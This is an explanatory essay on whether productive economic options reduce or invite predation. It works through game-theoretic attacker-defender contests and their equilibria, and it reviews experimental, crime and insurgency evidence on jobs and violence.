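# Do productive alternatives reduce predation? How to work out when an option to produce wealth replaces attack and when it invites it

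## Predation, production and the question to be answered

People, groups and states can gain wealth by spending resources either to create new wealth, which is production, or to take wealth that another party holds or produces, which economists call predation. Predation includes more than violence. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer counts lawsuits, strikes and back-biting for promotion as struggles of the same kind, since each shifts wealth from one party to another and uses some of it up in the process.

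An old idea holds that production and predation compete for the same labor, so a party with productive work to do will attack less. Governments act on this idea when they pay for job training in towns where militias recruit, and diplomats appeal to it when they promise that trade will bring peace. But production also creates more wealth to steal. Anyone deciding whether to offer a productive alternative needs to know which effect will be larger in their case.

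### A man who can farm or rob

A man has one free day. He can work in his own field and earn two sacks of grain, or he can try to rob his neighbour, who has six sacks in a barn. Farming is his productive option, an opportunity to produce that he can use instead of fighting or, in other versions of the story, as well as fighting. The two sacks he gives up by robbing are the opportunity cost of the robbery. The neighbour's grain is the prize, the wealth that a successful attacker takes.

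Here the man is the attacker and the neighbour is the defender, who holds the wealth and may spend something to protect it. Many real conflicts are asymmetric in this way. Reddmann (2024), in *Peaceful alternatives to asymmetric conflict*, reports that in two-thirds of about 2,000 conflicts between states since 1816, one state wanted a change in territory, policy or government and the other did not.

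Now suppose the neighbour has a choice too. He can sit up and guard the barn, losing two sacks' worth of work, or do his usual work and leave it open. Assume that a guard always stops the robber and that the robber takes everything if he attacks an open barn. What should each of them do?

No pair of fixed habits is stable. If the neighbour never guards, the man should rob, because six sacks beat two. If the man always robs, the neighbour should guard, because losing two sacks is better than losing six. If the neighbour always guards, the man should farm. If the man always farms, guarding is a waste, so the neighbour stops and the man should rob again.

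In a Nash equilibrium, no side can gain by changing its choice alone. No pair of fixed habits meets this condition here, but a pair of mixed strategies does, in which each side picks among its actions with set probabilities. Suppose the neighbour guards two times in three and the man robs one time in three. A robbery then brings in six sacks one time in three, or two on average. The field yields the same, so the man does equally well by robbing or farming. An open barn loses two sacks on average, which is what a guard costs, so the neighbour does equally well whether or not he guards. Neither can gain by changing his own odds, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

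The odds can represent how often people in each position choose each action, so they are useful even if nobody chooses at random. Actual people depart from these odds, sometimes by a lot. Reddmann sensibly treats the equilibrium as a benchmark against which to compare what players do.

### The case for substitution

The simple argument is that if a man can earn more from his field, he will rob less. Several writers originated this argument, but they did not all mean the same thing by it.

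John Stuart Mill drew the distinction between predation and production at the end of his treatise on political economy. He lamented how much of the world's effort and talent people spend on injuring one another or protecting themselves from injury, and he wanted governments to turn that effort towards making nature serve human needs. Two of his ideas have lasted. He counted the defender's effort as waste along with the attacker's, so an owner who sits up every night guarding a barn wastes effort even if nobody ever robs it. He also thought the effort could be moved from one use to the other. But he did not claim that offering people better work would by itself cause this shift. In that passage, he had in mind government's ordinary function of forbidding and punishing harm.

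As far as Garfinkel and Skaperdas know (*Economics of Conflict*, 2007), the Norwegian Trygve Haavelmo was the first economist to model the choice between producing and grabbing, in a 1954 book. He used general equilibrium, solving for everyone's choices together, so one party's gain from grabbing depends on how much the others make and grab. He wanted to understand why some countries are rich and others poor. According to the University of Oslo's *Main research areas*, he rejected the usual answers (natural resources, skill, a head start) because they partly assume what they are meant to explain. Economists took up his statistical work, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that this model had no discernible impact. The subject revived only decades later, largely through Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman. Moene (2012), in *Dissimilarities in Economic Evolution*, returned to the book and built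 a development model that includes "grabbing", in which small differences in starting resources and institutions can produce large gaps between similar countries.

The substitution argument in its cleanest form comes from the study of crime. Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment*, an article of 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from using his time and other resources elsewhere. Criminals in this account want the same things as everyone else and face different costs and benefits. If the offence yields Y, the chance of conviction is p and the punishment is equivalent to losing f, then the expected utility of offending is

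p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U converts income into how much the person values it. For someone who cares only about the average number of sacks, this comes to Y − pf. Give our man a haul of six sacks, one chance in four of conviction and a punishment worth eight, and robbery is worth 6 − 2 = 4. A field that pays two sacks will not keep him at home. A field that pays five will. Becker drew the conclusion himself: a rise in the income available from legal activities reduces the incentive to enter illegal ones.

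This is a good argument, and it may cover most of what matters for a pickpocket in a large city, but it leaves out the victim. Police and courts set the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment, and the individual takes both as given. The man at the barn, however, faces a neighbour who is thinking about him. Becker knew that potential victims also spend on protection, and listed this among the relations a full account would need, but he left it for a later part of the article. Hirshleifer credits a 1982 paper by Göran Skogh and Charles Stuart as apparently the first to model both offence and defence in a contest over income.

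For nations, the argument is usually traced to John Maynard Keynes, who opposed the peace terms imposed on Germany after the First World War. In *The Economic Consequences of the Peace*, he warned that if the victors set out to impoverish Central Europe, "vengeance, I dare predict, will not limp." Reddmann, Pliskin and colleagues (2024), in *Costly Peace and Wasteful Conflict*, read this as a conjecture that a ruined Germany might seek prosperity through renewed attack. On that reading, Keynes's argument about states resembles Becker's about individuals.

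In the passage itself, however, which Keynes reprinted in *Essays in Persuasion*, he foresaw a civil war between reaction and revolution that would destroy civilisation whoever won, driven by despair and revenge rather than by a comparison of the returns to steel and to invasion. The distinction matters for policy. If poverty leads to attack because attack now pays better than work, the effect of a productive alternative depends on the wage it offers. If poverty leads to attack because people feel wronged, the same money may do nothing, or may work for reasons that have little to do with wages.

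Usher (1989), in *The Dynastic Cycle and the Stationary State*, analysed a society of farmers, rulers and bandits in which population growth makes the farmers poorer and leaves the rulers less surplus per head. If poverty does not stop population growth in time, the surplus shrinks until the rulers become bandits themselves.

### Something to steal

An argument at least as old points the other way. Adam Smith held that an industrious and therefore wealthy nation is the one its neighbours are most likely to attack. He also held, as AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Militias, Standing Armies, and National Defense* recounts, that defending a society grows more expensive as the society advances. If the neighbour gets a better plough, his barn holds twelve sacks, and the man has more to steal. If the man gets the same plough, he can grow more by staying in his own field, but the neighbour's fuller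 barn also gives him more reason to raid.

Reddmann and colleagues state both thoughts and describe the findings on them as mixed. On one side they cite evidence that job opportunities make former offenders less likely to commit burglary. On the other they cite work on the "natural resource curse", where countries rich in resources turn up more often in ethnic clashes and more often as targets of aggression. (These are patterns across countries. They do not by themselves show that the oil caused the attack.)

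Predation also affects production. Hirshleifer points out that whether people plant a crop or build a factory depends partly on whether they can protect it from invaders, including those who act under colour of law, such as tax collectors. A neighbour who expects to be robbed may not use a better plough even if he has one.

So one effect pulls the man towards the field and the other towards the barn. Guessing which is bigger does not settle the question, and the story of the barn is simple enough to show why.

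Doubling what the man earns in his field, from two sacks to four, does not change how often he robs in equilibrium, which is still one time in three. He must rob just often enough to leave the neighbour indifferent between guarding and not guarding, and that rate depends on the six sacks in the barn and the cost of a guard, not on the man's wage. But because the man now has more to lose by robbing, the neighbour guards only one time in three, down from two in three. The share of days on which a robbery succeeds therefore doubles, from one in nine to two in nine. The man gives up robbing altogether only when the field pays more than the whole barn is worth.

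Now suppose the man's wage is two sacks again and the neighbour's harvest doubles to twelve. If a guard still costs two sacks, robberies fall by half, to one day in six, even though there is more to steal. The neighbour has more to protect, so a lower risk of robbery is enough to make him post a guard. But if he has to give up a day's work in his field to stand guard, and the field now yields twice as much, guarding costs four sacks and the man goes back to robbing one day in three.

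This argument should not be taken as a forecast, because it applies to a game with one size of robbery and one kind of guard. If the two sides can choose how much to spend, as in the attack-and-defence contest where the attacker must outspend the defender to win, the man's outside wage can reduce his attacks. Working out the wage's effect requires solving the game, because the defender responds to a change in the attacker's temptation and the attacker responds in turn.

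### What the answer turns on

The label "economic opportunity" is far too vague to show whether an option to produce wealth will replace attack or invite it. We need a few specific facts about the option, and answering four questions provides most of them.

1. Who gets the option? A training course for young men whom a militia is trying to recruit reaches mainly would-be attackers. A new seed variety reaches the men and the neighbours they might rob. A mine on the defender's land may reach only the defender, and then the attacker's opportunity cost has not moved at all.

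2. What does it cost, relative to the means of the party that uses it? Many productive activities have a minimum outlay, below which they pay nothing: half a plough turns no soil. An outlay that a rich party hardly notices may take most of what a poor one has, so the same technology can leave one of them with plenty to spend on fighting and the other with almost nothing.

3. Can a party still attack while using it? Becker's reasoning needs the two uses of time to exclude each other. A man who farms by day and robs by night gives up no grain to do it, however well the farm pays. He only gives some up once the robbing eats into the hours or the money that farming needs.

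4. Can an attacker take the proceeds? Grain in a barn is capturable output, wealth that a successful attacker carries off. A skill, or a wage paid into a distant bank, is closer to secure output, which stays with its producer even after a defeat. Guns-and-butter models, in which each side divides its resources between arms and production, commonly let the arms decide who gets everything that both sides made, and that assumption alone can change the result.

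The answers interact, so they can't be scored separately and added up. Making production easier for an attacker helps if he must give up his weapons to produce. It may do harm if he can produce while staying armed, or if it increases the wealth within his reach. A productive option for the defender can also help or harm. It adds to the prize and, if it absorbs his resources, leaves fewer for defense.

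The evidence comes from laboratory games played for real money, from studies of how violence changes with prices and incomes (many of them on civil wars), and from trials of programmes that offer work to people likely to fight. The laboratory games isolate the mechanism by leaving out nearly everything else about a conflict. The field studies examine real conflicts, where it is hard to separate the effect of higher wages from the effect of having more to seize.

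## Solving the conflict without a productive option

In the barn example, the sizes of the robbery and the guard were fixed. Most attackers and defenders also choose how many resources to commit. For example, a militia decides how many men to send, and a village decides how many to post on watch. Before adding a productive option, we need to solve a conflict in which both sides make that choice and neither can produce anything.

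### The rules

The contest comes from the psychologists Carsten De Dreu and Jörg Gross. Most game theory of conflict concerned rivals who compete for the same reason, such as two countries that both want to dominate the world. In *Revisiting the form and function of conflict* (2019), De Dreu and Gross wanted a game in which one side competes to gain and the other to avoid losing.

The attacker and the defender each start with the same endowment, E. They simultaneously choose how much to spend, with the attacker spending a on attack and the defender spending d on defence. Each can spend any amount from 0 to E, and neither gets the money back. If a is greater than d, the attacker takes everything the defender has left, so the attacker finishes with (E − a) + (E − d) and the defender with nothing. If a is less than or equal to d, the attacker finishes with E − a and the defender with E − d.

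Under these rules, defence helps the defender by making an attack less likely to succeed and by leaving less for a successful attacker to take. Sheremeta (2019), in *The Attack and Defense Games*, therefore compares the contest to an all-pay auction with externalities. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. The externality here is that the defender's bid shrinks the prize.

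### Why no fixed plan lasts

Reddmann and colleagues use an example in which each side has 4 units and spends in whole units, so the game fits in a small table. The attacker's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Defence 0 | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Defence 3 | Defence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack 0** | 4, 4 | 4, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Attack 1** | 7, 0 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 3, 1 | 3, 0 |
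| **Attack 2** | 6, 0 | 5, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Attack 3** | 5, 0 | 4, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Attack 4** | 4, 0 | 3, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

(Their printed version gives the attacker 0 for an attack of 3 against a defence of 4. Under the rules it keeps 1.)

If the defender spends nothing, the attacker should spend 1, take all 4 units and finish with 7. A defender that expects this should also spend 1, which saves its other 3 units. But against a defence of 1, the attacker should spend 2 and finish with 5, so the defender should spend 2. The attacker would then have to spend 3 to capture the remaining 2 units, which would leave it with 3, less than the 4 it keeps by staying at home. If it stays at home, the defender has wasted 2 units and should spend nothing, and the cycle starts again.

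The defender always wants to match the attacker's spending, while the attacker wants to spend either one unit more than the defender or nothing. People seem to play this way. De Dreu and Gross report an experiment in which 35 pairs each played 40 rounds together. Attackers spent more when their partner had recently defended little, and those who did this most consistently earned the most.

As in the barn example, the equilibrium is in mixed strategies. In the small game, the attacker spends nothing half the time, 1 unit a sixth of the time and 2 units a third of the time. The defender spends nothing a quarter of the time, 1 unit a third of the time and 2 units five-twelfths of the time.

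Neither side can gain by changing its odds. Against that defender, an attacker that stays at home has 4 units. An attacker that spends 1 keeps 3 and captures 4 units one time in four, for an average of 4. An attacker that spends 2 keeps 2, and captures 4 units one time in four and 3 units one time in three, which also averages 4. Spending 3 gives slightly less, about 3.83. The defender averages 2 units whether it spends 0, 1 or 2, and only 1 unit if it spends 3.

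### Deriving the strategies for any endowment

If each side can spend fractions of a unit, one pair of formulas covers every size of endowment. The number 0.368, which appears throughout, is 1 divided by Euler's number, about 2.718. Euler's number is usually written as e, but this section uses decimals to avoid confusion with the endowment.

Here too, each side's odds must leave the other side indifferent, so the attacker's indifference determines the defender's strategy, and vice versa.

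Take the attacker's indifference. Suppose the attacker raises its spending by a small amount h, from x to x + h. This costs h for certain. It helps only if the defender's spending happens to lie in the narrow band between x and x + h, and in that case the attacker now captures about E − x. For the attacker not to care either way, the expected gain must equal the cost:

(chance that the defence lies in the band) × (E − x) = h.

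The chance is therefore h/(E − x). Adding up all the bands from 0 to x gives the defender's cumulative distribution, the chance that it spends x or less:

D(x) = ln(E/(E − x)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A probability cannot go above 1, and this one reaches 1 when E/(E − x) equals 2.718, which happens at x = 0.632E. The defender never spends more than that. Neither does the attacker, because an attack of 0.632E already beats everything the defender might do.

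Adding up from zero assumes that the defender does not spend exactly zero with positive probability, which still has to be shown. If it did, the attacker would always do better by spending a tiny amount than by spending nothing, so it would attack every time. A defender that spent nothing would then always lose everything, and it could do better by spending enough to be safe.

Now take the defender's indifference. If the defender spends x, it keeps E − x as long as the attack is no bigger than x. Write A(x) for the chance that the attacker spends x or less. The defender's average payoff is then (E − x) × A(x). At the limit of 0.632E the defender is certainly safe and keeps 0.368E, so every smaller defence must also pay 0.368E on average. This gives

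A(x) = 0.368E/(E − x).

At x = 0 the formula comes to 0.368. The attacker makes no attack at all 37% of the time.

Betto and Thomas (2023), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, solve a broad class of contests in much the same way. They use each side's indifference between spending levels to find the probabilities with which its rival chooses them, then find the level at which those probabilities add up to 1. Any leftover probability, which at most one side can have, goes to spending zero. Their proof that the equilibrium is unique does not cover this contest, because it assumes that extra spending always lowers a player's payoff, and a defeated defender finishes with nothing however much it spent. But De Dreu, Pliskin and colleagues (2021), in *Political games of attack and defence*, report that the attack-and-defence contest also has a unique equilibrium.

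### What the solution implies

The average attack is 0.264E and the average defence is 0.368E. Each average equals the upper limit of 0.632E minus the area under that side's cumulative curve, which is 0.368E for the attacker and 0.264E for the defender.

The attacker wins 37% of all contests. Since it attacks only 63% of the time, about 58% of the attacks it launches succeed.

Weak attacks are rare. In the smooth version, an attack near the upper limit is about seven times as likely as one near zero. This is because a defender that has spent little still has a lot to protect, so even a small risk of a slightly larger attack justifies spending a bit more. As it spends more, it has less left to protect, and it takes a larger risk to justify the next unit. *Conflict misperceptions between citizens and foreigners across the globe* (Romano, Gross and De Dreu, 2022) lists the odds for an endowment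 of 10 in whole units. The attacker spends nothing 40% of the time, 1 unit 4% of the time, and 6 units, the most it ever spends, 20% of the time. The defender spends nothing 10% of the time.

For an endowment of 20, which Reddmann and colleagues used, the smooth formulas and the whole-unit solution compare as follows.

| With E = 20 | Smooth formulas | Whole units |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no attack | 37% | 40% |
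| Average attack | 5.3 | 4.96 |
| Average defence | 7.4 | 7.04 |
| Most that either side spends | 12.6 | 12 |
| Attacker wins | 37% | 33% |
| Attacker's average payoff | 20 | 20 |
| Defender's average payoff | 7.4 | 8 |

The whole-unit game is slightly better for the defender because the attacker has to beat the defender by a full unit, and ties, which almost never happen in the smooth version, are common. This is why Méder, de Dreu and Gross (2022) state in *Equilibria of Attacker-Defender Games* that attackers win about a third of these contests.

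The attacker's average payoff is exactly 20, the amount E it started with. Staying at home is one of the choices it mixes between and always yields E, so its attacks must yield E on average too. The attacker therefore captures as much on average as it spends on attacking, 5.3 units.

Out of its 20 units, the defender spends 7.4 on defence, loses 5.3 to the attacker and keeps 7.4. The two sides together use up 12.6 of their 40 units in the conflict, and the whole loss falls on the defender. If the attacker could commit itself to never attacking, the defender would be 12.6 units better off and the attacker would be no worse off on average. But a promise alone would not work, because a defender that believed it would stop spending on defence, and attacking would then be very profitable.

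### When one side is richer

Méder and colleagues studied unequal endowments, an extension De Dreu and Gross had left open, and found that attackers become particularly aggressive when they are about one-third poorer than defenders. This follows from the 0.632 limit, even though a poorer attacker has less to fight with.

In the derivation above, the prize and the limit on spending both depend on the defender's endowment. The attacker's own endowment matters only if it is too small to pay for the largest attack, which is 0.632 of the defender's endowment. Any attacker with at least that much uses the same strategy and spends, on average, 0.264 of the defender's endowment. This is 26% of the attacker's own endowment when the two sides are equal. The share rises as the attacker gets poorer, up to 42% when it is 37% poorer than the defender and can only just pay for the largest attack.

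Below that point the attacker runs out of money. Call its endowment W. The defender can now make itself completely safe by spending W, and it does so with whatever probability the formula for D(x) leaves over. Its payoff is then E − W, and running through the same indifference condition gives a chance of no attack equal to 1 − W/E. An attacker with half the defender's means stays at home half the time. For a defender with 20 units, the formulas give these averages:

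| Attacker's endowment | Average attack | Share of attacker's endowment | Average defence | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | 14% | 4.3 | 4% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 31% | 6.9 | 19% |
| 12.6 | 5.3 | 42% | 7.4 | 37% |
| 20 | 5.3 | 26% | 7.4 | 37% |
| 30 | 5.3 | 18% | 7.4 | 37% |

De Dreu and colleagues describe the same shape. The attacker's chance of success climbs steeply until the attacker has about two-thirds of the defender's resources, then stays flat even if the attacker becomes much richer.

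"Aggressive" therefore has to mean aggressive relative to the attacker's means. An attacker with 12.6 units spends no more in total than one with 30. The table also has an awkward implication for anyone hoping to buy peace with cash. Giving money to the attacker never reduces its attacks in this contest. If it already has 12.6 units or more, the money changes nothing, and if it has less, the money pays for more attacks. (A productive option differs from cash because using it can tie up part of the endowment.)

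Making the defender richer has a less regular effect. If the attacker's endowment stays at 20 units and the defender's rises from 20 to 31.6, the average attack rises from 5.3 to about 8.4. Beyond that point the attacker can no longer threaten the defender's whole endowment, and the average attack falls. When the defender has 40 units, the average attack is 6.1 and the attacker wins only 19% of the time.

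### What people spend

This solution assumes that players care only about their own money and are neutral about risk. People spend far more than such players would. Romano and colleagues had 12,863 people in 51 countries play the contest against foreigners. Each player had 10 units, each worth a minute's average wage in the player's country. In equilibrium, players would spend an average of 2.62 units on attack and 3.38 on defence. The participants spent 5.36 on attack and 5.44 on defence, or 54% of their endowments instead of the predicted 30%. They got no feedback between decisions, so they had little chance to learn, but Reddmann and colleagues also found overspending among pairs who played 60 rounds with feedback and no productive option.

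The attacks are hard to explain as a sensible reply to heavy defence. An attacker facing a defence of 5 has to spend 6 to win 5, so it does better by not attacking.

De Dreu and colleagues trace the excess to what people want, how well they reason and what they believe about their rivals. Some people enjoy winning or dislike the other player, and Sheremeta considers spite a more realistic assumption about attackers than a dislike of inequality, which would make them hold back. Mentally tired attackers attack more aggressively, while tired defenders behave much as before. On beliefs, Romano and colleagues found that people defended least against opponents from the countries whose citizens attacked most (the correlation across countries was −0.44). They defended more against people from rich countries and from countries with a long record of international disputes, though neither characteristic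 predicted how much those people attacked.

An attacker who has misjudged the odds may respond to a better wage once he learns what attacking earns him, but one who attacks out of spite or because he feels wronged may not.

The theory predicts who wins better than it predicts how much each side spends. In the laboratory contests that De Dreu and Gross pooled, defenders survived 66.4% of the time, close to the two-thirds that the whole-unit solution implies. Both sides overspend, which partly cancels out in who wins but adds to the total waste. De Dreu and Gross also found that only 25% of almost 1,500 militarised disputes between states ended in favour of the state that wanted change. This loosely fits the model but is weak support for it, because states choose which disputes to start and attackers can fail for many reasons outside the model.

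## Asking whether the attacker can produce and attack at once

In the contest so far, an attacker that chooses not to attack keeps its endowment. Suppose it can now also spend part of that endowment on production. Reddmann and colleagues make production all or nothing, so a party receives a reward of k if it spends at least T on production, and nothing otherwise. The net gain, s = k − T, must be positive, or nobody would produce. A party's total spending on production and conflict cannot exceed its endowment, E.

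In their game, both sides can produce. Giving only the attacker this option shows how it changes the attacker's incentives before the target's wealth starts to change as well. The defender still has E, but cannot add to it or take the attacker's reward.

The attacker can spend up to E − T on conflict and still produce. If it stays within that limit, it collects s on top of whatever the contest brings. If it spends more, it gives up s. The option to produce therefore penalizes only attacks larger than E − T, each by s.

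### A small example

Take the game in which each side has 4 units and spends in whole units, and let production cost 3 and pay 5, as in Reddmann and colleagues' own illustration. The net gain is 2 and the room for both is 1. The defender's payoffs stay as they were. The attacker's are now:

| | Defence 0 | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Defence 3 | Defence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack 0** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
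| **Attack 1** | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Attack 2** | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Attack 3** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Attack 4** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

An attack of 2 or more never earns the attacker more than 6, the amount it is certain to get by producing without attacking. So it spends 0 or 1 on attack, and the defender never needs to spend more than 1 on defence.

A defender that spends 1 on defence is safe and keeps 3. A defender that spends nothing keeps 4 if no attack comes and loses everything if one does, so it is indifferent between the two options when the attacker stays at home three times in four. The attacker spends 1 to attack and captures 4 if the defender has spent nothing, so it is indifferent between attacking and staying at home when the defender spends nothing one time in four.

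Without the option, the attacker stays at home half the time. Adding the option cuts the attacker's average spending from 0.83 units to 0.25, and the share of contests the attacker wins from just under one in four to one in sixteen.

Now let production cost 1 unit instead of 3. The room for both is 3 units, and the attacker never spent more than 2 on attack, so it collects the net gain from production and attacks exactly as before, whether the reward is 2 units or 2,000.

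### Options that leave room for the strongest attack

The same holds for any endowment E. In the contest without production, neither side spends more than 0.632E, so if T is at most 0.368E, every attack that the attacker used to make still leaves enough to produce. The option adds s to the payoff of each of those attacks and to the payoff of staying at home, so the comparisons between them don't change. Attacks larger than 0.632E were already a waste, and an attacker who makes one may now lose s as well.

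With 20 units each, this covers every option that costs up to 7.4. If T is 5, the average attack stays at 5.3 and the attacker refrains 37% of the time, as it would with no option at all. (Real attackers overspend, so a few of them might launch attacks above 15 units, and for those the option would cost something. Theory gives no reason to expect more than that.)

### Options that do not

If T is more than 0.368E, the strongest attacks require the attacker to give up production. The derivation below works directly from the payoffs and does not follow a published proof.

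Start by supposing that s is large enough to keep the attacker from ever spending more than E − T. A defender that spends exactly E − T is then certain to be safe, and it keeps T. In the contest without production, safety left it with 0.368E, so T takes the place of 0.368E in the attacker's formula. The chance that the attacker spends x or less becomes

A(x) = T/(E − x).

At x = 0 this is T/E, the chance that the attacker makes no attack. The average attack, worked out as before, is

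E − T − T ln(E/T).

The attacker collects s at every spending level up to E − T, so s doesn't affect its choice among those levels, and the old formula for the defender's spending, ln(E/(E − x)), still applies. At x = E − T the cumulative probability is ln(E/T), which is less than 1 if the option is expensive. The defender puts the remaining probability, 1 − ln(E/T), on spending exactly E − T.

It remains to check that the attacker really will stop at E − T. If it goes a hair beyond, it also beats the defender that spent exactly E − T, and from that defender it captures T. The expected gain is T × (1 − ln(E/T)) and the loss is s. The attacker therefore never goes beyond the room for both as long as

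s ≥ T(1 − ln(E/T)).

With 20 units each, the formulas give:

| Cost of production (T) | Smallest reward for the full effect (k) | No attack | Average attack | Average defence | Attacker wins | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 or less | no effect at any reward | 37% | 5.3 | 7.4 | 37% | 7.4 |
| 10 | 13.1 | 50% | 3.1 | 6.9 | 19% | 10 |
| 12 | 17.9 | 60% | 1.9 | 6.1 | 11% | 12 |
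| 16 | 28.4 | 80% | 0.4 | 3.6 | 2% | 16 |

The option directly discourages only the attacker's strongest attacks, but it also leads the attacker to stay at home more often because it changes how much the defender must spend to be safe. Without strong attacks, the defender can be fully safe by spending only E − T. It will then risk spending nothing only if attacks are rare, so attacks must be rare in equilibrium.

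The row for T = 10 has the same figures as the contest against an attacker that owns only 10 units. A costly option with a good enough reward has the same effect on the fighting as taking away everything the attacker would need for production, except that the attacker ends up richer by s. The defender also gains, though it produces nothing. With T = 12, its average payoff rises from 7.4 to 12.

### When the reward is too small

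If the reward is below the figure in the table, the attacker sometimes gives up production to make a strong attack. The option to produce still helps, but not as much.

The attacker now has to be indifferent between stopping at E − T and going a little further. This happens when the defender spends exactly E − T with probability s/T, because the extra capture of T, s/T of the time, just makes up for the loss of s. The rest of the defender's probability spreads out as before, up to a higher limit. Running through the same steps as above, the chance of no attack comes to

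0.368 × exp(s/T),

where exp(s/T) is Euler's number raised to the power s/T. If s is close to zero, this is the familiar 37%.

If a productive option costs 12 out of 20 units and pays 13, the average attack falls from 5.3 to 4.7. If it pays 15, the average attack is 3.5, and the attacker abandons production in about a fifth of contests. If it pays 17.9, the average attack falls to 1.9, and higher payoffs don't reduce it further. A payoff of 40 would make the attacker much richer, but the average attack would still be 1.9.

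Raising the cost without raising the net gain can also backfire. With a net gain of 6, an option that costs 12 brings the average attack down to 1.9, one that costs 16 only to 2.6, and one that takes the whole endowment only to 3.1. An attacker that has already sacrificed its pay to make a small attack has nothing further to lose by making a large one. (People who set the same punishment for minor and serious crimes run into this problem as well.)

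So the attacker holds back most when production takes a lot of its resources and also yields a lot. Méder and colleagues likewise conclude that attackers refrain most when they alone can produce and production has a high benefit and a high cost. Attacks stop completely only when production takes the attacker's whole endowment and brings a net gain at least as large as everything the defender has, as in the example of the man at the barn.

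If a productive option takes the whole endowment, even a weak attack means giving it up, so the option acts as a flat charge for attacking. Betto and Thomas consider such a charge in a different model, in which an attacker invades a territory and fighting uses up the territory's value. They suggest that any positive cost of taking part would discourage aggression if it fell on the aggressor. In the attack-and-defence contest, a flat charge of 6 units also raises the chance of no attack from 37% to 50%.

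### Cheap for whom?

So far both sides have had the same endowment. If the attacker has W and the defender has E, an attacker that spends T on production has W − T left for attack. The option to produce changes nothing as long as that remainder is at least 0.632E, so an outlay can be large, both in itself and relative to what the defender owns, and still displace no attacks. For example, against a defender with 20 units, an attacker with 40 could spend 27 on production and have enough left for the strongest attack it would ever want to make.

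By contrast, an attacker with 12.6 units can only just pay for its strongest attack, so spending on any productive option cuts into its fighting. An option that costs 5 units and returns at least 11.4 lowers its average attack from 5.3 to 1.7, but has no effect on an attacker with 20 units. So a modest productive option restrains the attackers that fight hardest relative to their wealth.

### What the option pays and what it displaces

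The first thing to find out about a productive alternative is what a party would have to stop doing to earn income from it. People who propose such alternatives usually ask how well they pay. That is the right question for Becker's offender, who has to choose between work and crime, but if a party can do both, the pay matters only to the extent that attacking puts it at risk.

A job with fixed hours shows the difference. Suppose a man's week has 20 blocks of four hours, each worth as much to him as one unit of his target's wealth. A part-time job of 20 hours takes 5 blocks and leaves him 15, more than the 12.6 he would put into his strongest attack. Doubling his hourly wage still leaves him enough time for that attack. A 48-hour job takes 12 blocks and leaves him only 8. If it pays the equivalent of 18 blocks, the time he spends on attack falls from an average of 21 hours a week to between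 7 and 8.

To prevent an attack, work must also take up the hours that the attack needs. Even a job that takes all of a man's time may leave his weapons and savings available for use in an attack.

A one-off grant does not displace attack, which is why cash never reduced attacks in the contest without production. A grant of 6 units gives the attacker the same gain as an option that costs 12 and pays 18, but only the option cuts its average attack to 1.9. If the donor can see attacks and take the grant back after any of them, the grant becomes the flat charge described above and the average attack falls to 3.1.

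The nearest laboratory parallel is a pair of experiments by Reddmann in which defenders could hand over part of their endowment before the contest began. This option reduced conflict overall. But in the rounds where defenders made a transfer, they defended less and attackers did not spend significantly less, so attackers won more often. In the second experiment, attackers used small gifts to fund more aggression. Unlike a gift from the target, a grant from a third party would not shrink the prize. If anything, this difference makes the result more discouraging, because the attackers in the experiments had less left to win.

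### Whether real attackers do both

Some attackers produce and attack at once, but whether they can depends heavily on the kind of attack. Fagan and Freeman (1999), in *Crime and Work*, sort offences by how they compete with a legal job. Drug dealing takes a lot of time and skill. Burglary, robbery and car theft take so little time that it probably does not affect the decision to commit them. Theft from an employer requires a job, so in that case the productive option makes the predation possible.

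Even the time-consuming offences can be combined with legal work. Fagan and Freeman cite a 1990 study in which more than a quarter of young drug sellers also held legal jobs, and they describe many sellers who move in and out of legal jobs. They treat legal and illegal earning as a continuum.

But they also find that crime rates are higher where expected legal wages are lower, particularly among young men with few skills. One reason the wage matters, even though burglary takes so little time, is that a burglar who goes to prison loses his job. In the contest, every attack then carries an expected loss equal to the chance of conviction times the net gain from the job. With a net gain of 6 and a one in four chance of conviction, that loss is 1.5 units, which lowers the average attack only from 5.3 to 4.7. A job can thus restrain someone who has plenty of time for both work and attack, but much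 less than a job that takes up the time he needs to attack.

The net gain need not be all money, either. *Understanding Career Doubling Up*, based on interviews with 100 men in prison in Ohio, found that men who combined a legal job with crime kept the job partly out of pride or because they enjoyed the work. Pride would add to s, and so to the restraint, if the job left no room for crime, but these men's jobs did leave room. Because the sample includes only men who ended up in prison, it cannot show how many others gave up crime when they found work.

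Insurgents often fight only part-time. *The Occasional Taleban*, a report by the Institute for War and Peace Reporting, describes two young day labourers from the same district of Farah province in western Afghanistan, where a job pays about 200 afghanis, or four dollars. One digs ditches and paints houses, and the other attacks police checkpoints as a part-time Taliban fighter. Full-time work might well keep the second man from attacking checkpoints, but a few days' digging a month would leave him time to do both.

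Berman, Callen and colleagues (2009), in *Do Working Men Rebel?*, point out that aid programmes meant to keep young men out of insurgencies usually rest on the unstated assumption that nobody can hold a job and be an active insurgent at once. If so, violence should rise with unemployment, which they tested using local data from Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines. Places with higher unemployment did not have more attacks on government and allied forces, and if anything had fewer. Taking the three countries together, the data rule out a positive correlation with great confidence. Unemployment had no significant relationship with attacks that killed civilians.

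The study's evidence fits two explanations on the government's side better than it fits the idea that insurgents were both working and fighting, which the study does not show. Checkpoints and blast walls both suppress violence and damage the local economy, and poorer people may sell information about insurgents for less. Either effect could hide a tendency for jobs to draw men away from fighting.

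Berman and colleagues question another equally important assumption, that insurgent groups are short of recruits. In the contest, the attacker is a single party with a single budget. But an organisation with more volunteers than rifles can replace each man who takes a job, so its attacks need not fall even if the men it loses have no time to both work and fight.

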